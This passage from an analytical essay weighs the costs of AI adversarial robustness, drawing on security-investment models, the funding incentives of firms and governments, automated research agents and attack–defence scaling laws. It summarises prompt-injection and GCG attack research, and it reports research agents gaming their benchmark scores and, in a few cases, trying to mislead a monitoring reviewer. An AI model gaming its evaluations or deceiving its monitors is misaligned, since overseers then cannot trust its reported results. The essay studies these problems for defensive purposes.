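With this function, spending b removes the threat completely. (The original model doesn't allow that, so Willemson then changed the far end of the curve to fit, which leaves the result intact.) The highest possible ratio of best spending to expected loss is

((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1)

which approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. A technical condition in the original model, that the second derivative of S is continuous, keeps k above 2. Willemson saw no good reason for this condition. Without it k can fall towards 1, and the ratio approaches 100%.

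According to *SECAdvisor* (2023), another proof shows that the 37% rule holds when the logarithm of S is convex, that is, when each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the last one, or a smaller one. In Willemson's examples, the fraction grows as spending approaches b.

The lasting solution in the 2023 argument is much more like Willemson's case, because a fixed sum would end the threat. If so, it could be rational to spend almost as much as the expected loss. Expected losses of only 0.2% of world GDP could then justify a budget the size of information security's, and losses of 0.8% could justify one the size of the American military's.

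Even this may be too demanding, because Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, while a lasting solution would prevent losses for many years. At an interest rate of 5%, a research programme that cost $218 billion in total would break even if it permanently prevented losses of about $11 billion a year, or 0.01% of world GDP.

The model also assumes that nothing the firm does changes the chance of an attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who invests rationally, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude national assets and catastrophic losses, because people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. Gleave and McLean define a solution in terms of catastrophes, so the break-even losses in the table are probably too high for the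 attacks that matter most.

But one of Gordon and Loeb's results suggests that some systems are too vulnerable to be worth defending. In their second family, the first dollar of spending prevents αL · v · (−ln v) dollars of expected loss. Suppose αL is 10. If attacks succeed half the time, the first dollar prevents $3.47 of expected loss. If they succeed 95% of the time, it prevents only $0.49, so the firm should spend nothing. More than 95% of attacks succeeded against some of the AI systems in the previous section, and their owners might reasonably decide not to spend anything on robustness. In the first family, however, the most vulnerable systems warrant the most spending, and nobody knows which family describes AI systems better, if either does.

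### Who would bear the losses

In Gordon and Loeb's model, λ is the loss to the firm that decides how much to spend. Much of the damage from an exploited AI system would fall on other people. If a developer bears only a share s of the losses, it will act as if the expected loss were s × vL. The total loss needed to justify a budget of z then rises to

e × z / s

If s is 10%, losses would have to reach 5% of world GDP before developers had reason to spend as much as the world now spends on information security. Losses would have to reach 22% of world GDP to justify spending as much as the American military budget. This is a much more serious obstacle than the 37% rule. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) notes that the original model ignores network effects, and *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021)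 notes that it leaves out perverse incentives and the arrival of disruptive technology.

The share s is fairly high for prompt injection, since the customers it hurts can switch to a competitor. For a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, s is close to zero unless the law makes the developer pay.

Legal liability would raise s, the share of expected damage that a company bears, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so even the strictest liability rule leaves s at 5%.

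Insurance could raise spending on robustness a little. Insurers have a reason to test a system's robustness before setting a premium, and developers have a reason to improve it to get a lower premium. But insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, as house fires are. A weakness in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders in the same week, so insurers would probably cap what they cover.

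Even customers who bear the losses themselves may not pay extra for robustness if they can't tell good protection from bad. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break published defences, and anyone who had bought one of these because of its test results would have paid for protection that failed against such attacks. If customers won't pay extra for better protection, developers who spend more on it won't get their money back.

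Public tests such as FAR.AI's leaderboard reduce this problem, but they reveal little about differences among the top developers. Either of the two developers with perfect scores could have doubled its spending on safeguards without raising its score.

A lasting solution would also be hard to justify as an investment because competitors could copy it once it was public. Suppose it would cost $200 billion to find and would save the world $600 billion a year. The world would recover the cost in four months. But a developer that captured 1% of the savings would gain $6 billion a year, worth $120 billion today at a 5% discount rate. That is less than the solution would cost, so the developer would do better to wait for someone else to pay. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, which could share the cost more easily than thousands of small ones could. But some of them were slow to adopt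 even the defences that their competitors had already described publicly.

### Why governments might pay, and what they would buy

Governments are better placed than companies to pay for something that benefits everyone, because they can raise the money through taxes and have a reason to care about losses that no company would have to cover. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, compare the present with the early nuclear era. Nuclear weapons led to far more public support for science and military programmes, and to missile defences, bunkers and the interstate highway system. The researchers expect AI to require a change of similar scope, but warn that there has historically been a "deep reluctance" to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise.

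Recent military budgets fit both observations. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent 3.7% of its GDP on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. Germany's military spending stayed at or below 2% of GDP from 1991 until 2024, and then the government loosened its borrowing limits and promised to reach 3.5% by 2029. So governments can find large sums within a few years, but they tend to do it after a war or some other shock. In the United States, Congress has approved over $1 trillion for 2026, and SIPRI's Nan Tian says in StratPost's *SIPRI: Global Military Spending Rises in 2025* that spending could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027. That one-year increase would be about twice what the world spends on information security.

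Rules can also make organisations pay before any damage occurs. When Gartner updated its information security forecast in September 2026, the only growth rate it raised was for firewalls. Many existing firewalls can't run post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Gartner expects new post-quantum requirements to force governments, banks and defence organisations to replace their firewalls early, adding about $1.1 billion to spending in 2027. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, so these buyers are responding to deadlines rather than losses. A similar rule for AI robustness would be difficult to write at the moment, because there is no standard for a robust language model as clear as whether a firewall supports an approved algorithm.

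If the money came from defence budgets, much of it could pay for attack. The United States allocated $23.8 billion in 2025 to two classes of submarine, and Japan's military procurement focused largely on long-range strike weapons and surveillance. SIPRI's definition of military spending excludes civil defence, which is probably the closest existing equivalent to protecting the public from AI attacks.

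Generous and colleagues argue that the United States should itself search on a large scale for the threats that AI could create, since it can't otherwise know what its rivals might discover. They point out that when a solution is easy to check, a country can make an enormous number of attempts to find a vulnerability or a better offensive design, and only one has to succeed. They think preparing many different means of attack is "a safer bet" for preserving deterrence than trying to protect existing weapons systems against AI. A government that found a way to exploit a rival's AI systems would also be tempted to keep it secret, which would leave the same weakness unfixed in AI systems at home.

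A defence-sized budget for AI might therefore include a much smaller budget for robustness. If robustness received 5% of US military spending, it would get $48 billion a year. This is 17 times what organisations will spend on securing AI in 2026, but less than a quarter of what the world spent on information security in 2025.

### Whether money would buy robustness

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can bring the probability of a breach as close to zero as it likes by spending enough. Whether this holds for AI systems is disputed. If spending hardly lowers the probability of a breach, the first dollar prevents very little, and the right amount to spend may be nothing even if a breach would cause huge losses. Higher stakes lead to more spending only if there is something effective to buy. The premise about spending therefore depends partly on the premise about lasting solutions, since people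 who thought a solution impossible would have much less reason to fund the search for one.

The record up to 2023 was not encouraging. DensePure, the 2022 certified method that Gleave and McLean cited, could guarantee the right label for 54.6% of images against changes up to a certain size, all too small for a person to see. By comparison, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, labelled 62% of unaltered images correctly. Gleave and McLean knew of few neglected research directions that seemed likely to solve the problem soon, and were more enthusiastic about methods that keep working even when the AI systems involved are vulnerable. If they were right, extra money might do more good if spent on those methods than on robustness research.

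The layered safeguards of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that spending helps, but more of the same work may not produce a lasting solution. That probably requires new ideas, and doubling the number of researchers working on the same few approaches is unlikely to double the number of new ideas.

Computing power is easier to buy. A robustness programme as large as the world's 2025 information security budget could buy a great deal of it, since that budget equals about 8% of what Gartner expects the world to spend on AI in 2026. The programme would have to compete for chips with developers training more capable models, and it isn't clear how much protection the extra computing would bring.

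Skilled people are scarcer than chips. Information security already has a large budget, yet Software Strategies Blog cites a 2024 estimate by the professional body ISC2 that the world was short of 4.8 million cybersecurity workers. The gap had grown by 19% in a year while the workforce stayed about the same size. A robustness programme with $218 billion a year could pay 218,000 researchers a million dollars each, but that must be far more researchers than are qualified to do the work. Much of a sudden increase in funding would go on higher salaries at first, and some of the new recruits would come from other kinds of AI safety research. Gleave and McLean expected AI systems to take over part of the work. If they do, a larger budget could pay for more research without the years it takes universities to train more people.

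## Does automated research lower the cost of robustness more than the cost of attack?

By autumn 2026, AI agents had carried out small research projects for both attackers and defenders. Which side's costs fall by a larger percentage depends mostly on how much of each side's work still needs people.

### How much automation can save

Suppose AI systems take over a share s of the work on a research project, counted by what the work costs, and do it k times more cheaply. The project then costs

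(1 − s) + s/k

times what it did before. If s is 0.8 and k is 10, the work that people still do costs 0.2, the automated work costs 0.08, and the total is 0.28. Although the automated work is ten times cheaper, the whole project is only about 3.6 times cheaper. Even free AI labour could not bring the total below 0.2, whereas automating 90% of the work instead of 80% would bring it down to 0.19.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent roughly $4 an hour running an AI research agent. If an hour of the agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, k would be about 37, and the total, with s still at 0.8, would be 0.22. The $4 doesn't cover the computing power needed to train and test models, which costs the same whether a person or the agent designs the experiment.

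Suppose it costs $3 million to protect a system and $1 million to break it. If automation cuts both costs to 28% of their original level, they fall to $840,000 and $280,000, and defence is still three times as expensive as attack. Equal percentage cuts can still hurt defenders, because someone who could make $500,000 from the attack would not have paid $1 million for it but might well pay $280,000.

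Unequal savings from automation can substantially change the relative costs of attack and defence. If attackers can automate 95% of their work and defenders only 80%, and automated work costs a tenth as much as before, the cost of attack falls to 14.5% of its original level and the cost of defence to 28%. Defence then becomes nearly twice as expensive relative to attack as it was before.

### Attackers find out at once whether they have succeeded

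AI agents do research best when they can try something, get a score and try again. Attackers usually have such a score, because they can see whether the chatbot gave the forbidden answer or the browser agent sent the email. A defender can count how many known attacks a model resists, but that count is good evidence of robustness only if the attacks were strong. The defender also has to check that the model still does its ordinary job.

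Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) show in *CODEL* how misleading a defence's benchmark score can be. They rewrote 48 prompt injections from a standard benchmark to be less conspicuous, keeping the attacker's goal the same. The share that got past TSGuard, a system that checks an agent's actions, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. Research agents that had tuned either defence on the original 48 attacks would have received excellent scores, with no sign that the defence was more vulnerable to the rewritten ones.

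*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), discusses the same difficulty in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria and on which experts may disagree. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure what they care about directly, but alignment researchers mostly have to rely on indirect measures and judge what these imply.

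Robustness research contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Finding an attack is crisp, and so is training a model to stop every attack on a list. Judging whether the model will also stop attacks that nobody has thought of is fuzzy, and people have a poor record at it. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke defences whose designers had expected them to hold. If agents take over only the crisp tasks, attackers can automate nearly all of their work, while defenders still have to pay people to judge whether a defence will stop new attacks.

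Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If one model designs a defence and copies of it run the tests, all of them may overlook the same weakness, and a hundred tests that find nothing may be little better evidence than one.

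In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, a mistaken finding that a system is safe could lead a developer to deploy it before anyone finds the error. Robustness is somewhat easier in this respect, because everyday fraud and data theft reveal weaknesses while the losses are still small. But attackers might save a weakness that could cause a catastrophe until they were ready to use it, in which case small incidents would give no warning.

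### Automated attackers also work for defenders

Defenders can also use better automated attackers to test their own models. They can run an attacker against a model before release, fix the weaknesses it finds and use its successful attacks as training data. OpenAI does this with the automated attacker it trained against its browser agent. As attacks become more automated, defenders can try more of them instead of relying on rough judgements about whether they would work.

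*Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents improved on the best published attack algorithms, mostly by recombining known ideas. The paper argues that automated searches like this should now be the minimum test for any new defence. Developers can run such searches with full access to the model, which outsiders have only if the weights are open.

Yang and colleagues tested this reply by training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker used GLM-5.2 to search for prompt injections that still worked on the defender, favouring those it was slow to detect. The defender, a much smaller model called Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the attacks that had worked. It gained 2 points for refusing an attack and lost 8 when one succeeded, while a separate reward for progress on the user's task kept it from refusing everything. The two sides alternated for ten rounds.

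On AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark, the defence cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, so the defence did not reduce performance on this measure, although some of the gain may reflect practice at that kind of task.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the training with one side held fixed.

| Which side adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
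|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

A defender trained against a fixed set of attacks learns that set, which makes it seem to do best. But on the benchmark test, it let through 9.7% of attacks, more than twice as many as the defender whose attacker had kept adapting. The last row shows what anyone running an unpatched model can expect, including those running an old copy of an open-weight model. A defender benefits from automated attacks only if it keeps training on them.

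The jointly trained defence also did fairly well against attacks it had not trained on. Attacks from two other test suites, which adapt to the defence being tested, succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the next-best defence. Those rates are two to three times the 4.2% on the main benchmark. The defence's designers ran the tests themselves, using only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the second of these models, three rival defences let through fewer AgentDojo attacks but completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

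Automation can speed up patching too. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, works out variations that might cause the same failure, and trains the model on them. This is a sensible response to the problem with KataGo, where each patch stopped only a narrow set of attacks. The agent made Qwen2.5-7B more resistant to jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks. It achieved much less in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). The agent had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving the model's ordinary abilities, leaving 15% for the repair.

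### Agents that repair small models

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents the larger task of finding training methods to reduce each of ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Two of the ten concern adversarial robustness, namely compliance with jailbreaks in the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini and prompt injection in Qwen3.5-2B.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. An AI monitor checked the code first and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

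On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from resisting 40% of attacks to resisting 70% has closed half the gap to full resistance. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed on each, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one.

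According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale where 10 is worst.

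For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, including jailbreaks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could keep trying. The researchers then kept the best of the agents' roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and say researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

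The difference in price is more informative. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200. A defender can therefore get well over a hundred ideas, each already tried on a small model, for about the price of one untested human idea.

The version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows how much the results depended on the choice of tests. One team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, making the model worse on the second. Three other teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, improved on their own benchmarks, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

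Using several benchmarks largely solved this problem. That is encouraging for defenders, who can get more general protection by paying for a wider range of tests. However, Chen and colleagues assign the job of designing those tests to people. Their paper's title also limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which are those researchers already know how to measure.

The methods may also have reduced the models' general capabilities in ways the study's checks were too weak to detect. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points in the runs on jailbreaks, prompt injection and three other failures. The samples were so small that a method failed the check only if a score dropped by at least roughly 11 to 13 points, and all the observed drops were within the margin of error.

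The study also didn't test the finished models against an attacker trained or tuned to beat them, which is an important test of adversarial robustness. The benchmarks used stored attacks, though Petri's auditor did invent new ones.

### Agents that game their scores

An earlier experiment produced an even more impressive score and a clearer warning about scores in general. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A developer faces much the same problem when a helper model is weaker than the system it helps to train. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

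(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in another five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including computing.

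The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. When the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. Others retried with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, or worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, so the 97% does not depend on them.

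Chen and colleagues designed their later study to leave less room for cheating, but their monitor still flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that future ones might.

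Gaming of this sort hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose agent falsely reports finding an attack loses little, because the attacker discovers the error the first time the attack fails. But if an agent makes a defence look stronger than it is, the defender may deploy it and discover the weakness only through a real attack. Checking for this takes skilled people, which lowers the share of the work that defenders can automate.

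It's unclear how quickly cheating by research agents will decline. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote its own research agent, and the share of a separate set of programming tasks that the agent gamed fell from 55% to 32%. The human-designed agent gamed 39%. This is progress, especially since nobody was selecting for honesty, but an agent that cheats on about a third of its tasks still needs close supervision. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that research agents can't yet pinpoint this kind of cheating well enough, so defenders can't just leave the supervision to more agents.

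### What automated research has yet to deliver

None of these experiments gave the same agents equal budgets for attack and defence, so they can't show which side saves more. They do show that agents can cheaply improve on known methods for both sides. That may be almost all attackers need, because one working combination of known methods is enough. Defenders also need evidence that a method will keep working, and the agents have produced much less of it.

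Tests on production systems are few, with mixed results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method from the weak-to-strong experiment recovered 94% of the gap on maths but only 47% on coding, while the second-best recovered 75% on maths and made coding worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training set-up, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so it wasn't the strongest available. Wen and colleagues think a better attempt might have worked, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

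In a later, more successful trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, the agent had closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. However, the agent was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, and Anthropic's full training covers many problems besides these ten. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

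Costs could be quite different at full scale. The agents could make about 150 attempts because each took half an hour on one processor. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and each attempt will then take far more computing. In the formula, computing is a cost that automation doesn't reduce, so s will be lower for this kind of research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Attackers looking for weaknesses in such long tasks will also face high costs, but they can stop at the first success.

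Independent replication would also help. Both large studies came out of Anthropic and its fellows programme. Claude models did the research in both, and in the August study they also monitored it for cheating and judged the audits. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, this overlap could hide a shared blind spot. Anthropic has published the code, so other laboratories could repeat the work with different models as researchers and judges, and with human attackers at the end.

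The greatest uncertainty is whether agents can produce new ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the results were no better. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is plausible if the solution is similar to existing methods. But a lasting solution to adversarial robustness may well be different, since researchers have been working on such methods for over a decade.

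People with a few hours and no chance to experiment don't necessarily come up with more novel ideas than the agents do. For sycophancy and power seeking, AI judges rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 and 41 out of 100, slightly below the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42. When the researchers allowed only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning methods' novelty ratings rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audits, the more novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

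*Aligning Autoresearch* studied agents that create benchmarks and found a larger role for people. Humans were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas, and the best results came from people and agents working together. The August study's defences depended most on this same work of creating benchmarks. Until agents can invent good tests for untried attacks, defenders will have to keep paying people to do it.

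## If both sides spend more, which side gains?

If transformative AI brings larger budgets and cheaper research, attackers and defenders will both be able to invest more. Gleave and McLean thought it natural to start by assuming that the balance between them would stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe give reasons to expect the balance to shift as investment grows, in many cases toward attackers first and defenders later. Researchers have since measured how the resources needed to attack and defend language models change, though mostly for small models.

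### Gaps, then saturation

A wall along half of a country's border does little good, because an invader can go around it. Spending twice as much to cover the whole border makes the wall far more than twice as effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

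Their model of software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the software's developers have not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the two sides search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker can expect to end up with

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender missed. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

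| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 25% | 18.75 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, further effort by both reduces that number.

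Better tools have the same effect as more effort. If both sides start at 10 and automation makes each of them five times as productive, the attacker's zero-days rise from 9 to 25. At ten times, the attacker has none. The same technology could therefore hurt the defender for years before it helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the two sides' automated tools may find more of the same flaws than their human experts do, which would help the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker.

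The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, defenders have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

### Can anyone saturate the defence of an AI system?

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full protection of a weak point stops nearly every attack on it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
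- With less investment, the attacker can get through somewhere.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it gets through anywhere.

AI systems seem to meet all of these conditions, except perhaps that a rich enough defender can protect every weak point. Adversarial training usually stops the attacks a model has trained on, current defences have gaps, and an attacker often needs only one working jailbreak. But nobody can train a model on every possible prompt. A defender could therefore protect every weak point only if training on some attacks also protected against the rest, which it largely failed to do for KataGo.

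Missile defence shows what happens if saturation is impossible. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and every surviving missile hits. On average, two of ten missiles would hit, and twenty of a hundred, so the attacker gains whenever both sides increase equally. A ship surrounded by a solid wall of interceptors would be safe, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. AI developers would be in a similar position to the ship's defenders if their safeguards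 always missed a fixed fraction of attacks.

### A power law for attack and defence

A simple formula makes it easier to compare the two sides' spending. Let D be the computing power spent on defence and A the computing power an attacker needs for some fixed success rate, and suppose that

A = c × D^b

The constant c sets the initial cost of attack relative to defence, and the exponent b determines how that relative cost changes as spending rises. If the defender spends k times as much, the attacker must spend k^b times as much to keep up. To offset a k-fold increase in the attacker's spending, the defender must spend k^(1/b) times as much.

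| b | If the defender spends 100 times as much, the attacker needs | If the attacker spends 100 times as much, the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 0.8 | 40 times as much | 316 times as much |
| 1 | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.2 | 251 times as much | 46 times as much |

Suppose both sides multiply their spending by 100. If b is 0.5, the attacker needs ten times as much as before, so it has ten times what it needs. If b is 1.2, the attacker needs about 251 times as much as before, so it has about 40% of what it needs.

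A defender can still keep up when b is below 1, but has to outspend the attacker by a growing margin. If both sides start at $1 million and b is 0.5, the defender needs $10 billion to keep up once the attacker's budget reaches $100 million. That is several times what all organisations together will spend on securing AI in 2026.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, the ratio R(D) equals D^(1−b)/c, which rises with D when b is below 1 and falls when b is above 1. A power law with a constant exponent can therefore favour only one side as spending grows. Their zero-day model behaves differently. An attacker who wants one expected zero-day needs N/(N − D) units of effort, and the exponent at any given point works out as

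b = D/(N − D)

In a program with 100 flaws, b is 0.11 when the defender has found 10 of them, 1 when the defender has found 50, and 9 when the defender has found 90. So even if b is well below 1 at today's spending, it could later rise above 1 as the defender finds more flaws.

An exponent above 1 also doesn't guarantee that defenders will soon be better off in absolute terms. If an attack now costs a thousandth as much as the defence and b is 1.2, defence spending would have to grow by a factor of 10^15 before the two cost the same. Defenders may not need to spend that much to make attacks unprofitable.

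### Measuring the exponent

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave, 2025) provides the most direct measurements. The team studied two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They focused on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of two words is longer, because it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked on these tasks. They also tested whether Qwen2.5 would answer harmful requests.

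Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. It then swaps them one at a time, using the model's gradients to find promising changes. The added tokens look like gibberish but can make the model classify an ordinary email as spam. An attacker with more computing power can run more rounds of swaps.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On the film review task, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack, and on the word length task, size made no clear difference.

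Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 more examples and then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, without making the models noticeably worse on ordinary text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power in total, because each round used more.

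Howe and colleagues then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the line is the exponent b, which was below 1 at every model size they studied. For a model of a given size, an attacker therefore gains when both sides double their compute.

But the lines for larger models were higher and further to the left, meaning that attacks took more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. If this trend continued, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

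Both findings can hold at once because a developer can increase model size as well as adversarial training. Writing M for model size, suppose

A = k × M^g × D^b

with b at 0.5 and g at 0.7 (numbers chosen only for illustration). If M stays the same and D rises by a factor of 100, the attacker needs ten times as much. If both rise by a factor of 100, the attacker needs 100^1.2, or 251 times as much. The defender gains overall, although b is below 1 for every individual model. Developers already want larger models for their abilities, so they might get this benefit without paying for it out of a security budget.

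The long-run conclusion is an extrapolation, because Howe and colleagues never reached a model size at which defenders had the better slope. The lines could stop moving, or move too slowly to matter. Meta's Llama 3.1, by now an old open-weight model, has a 405-billion-parameter version, about 35 times the size of the largest model in the adversarial-training experiments. Filtering spam is much easier than answering open-ended questions or acting on a user's behalf. More capable models are also more attractive targets.

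The comparison also sets the compute for all of a model's adversarial training against the compute for attacking a single text. A defender can spread the training compute over everything the model ever reads. GCG, as the team used it, had to start again for every email, although attackers elsewhere can often reuse a jailbreak.

### Does defence take a smaller share of a larger model's budget?

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the team's public data to estimate how much defence a larger model needs. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick the most striking answer afterwards. The target was to cut the success rate of a 128-round GCG attack to 10% or less and keep it there at the next check, without losing more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

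On the spam task, the defence compute needed grew as M^0.60, where M is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model, with 2.6 billion parameters, was about 340 times the size of the smallest but needed about 33 times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute (the computing power used to train the original model), defence compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for the other three tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for word lengths was too uncertain to meet Canale's standard.

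The 0.60 relates defence to model size rather than attack to defence, so it isn't b, but it gives a rough idea of how much defenders gained as models grew. Each round of GCG takes more compute on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size, so the compute needed for the 128-round attack rose about 340-fold, while the compute needed to defend against it rose about 33-fold. Attack compute thus rose roughly as D^(1/0.60), or D^1.7. Canale doesn't report this exponent, and the interval for the 0.60 would allow anything from about 1.3 to 2.4. That whole range is above 1, which supports the idea that growth in model size favours defenders, at least on this task and against this attack.

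The analysis uses Howe and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Their training also differed by model size. The smallest models went through 60 rounds of adversarial training, while the largest in Canale's sample went through far fewer, with attacks that strengthened more quickly. This may have made small models appear to need unusually large amounts of compute to defend, and made the estimated exponent too low. The four smallest models shared the same training schedule, but they alone give an exponent anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87.

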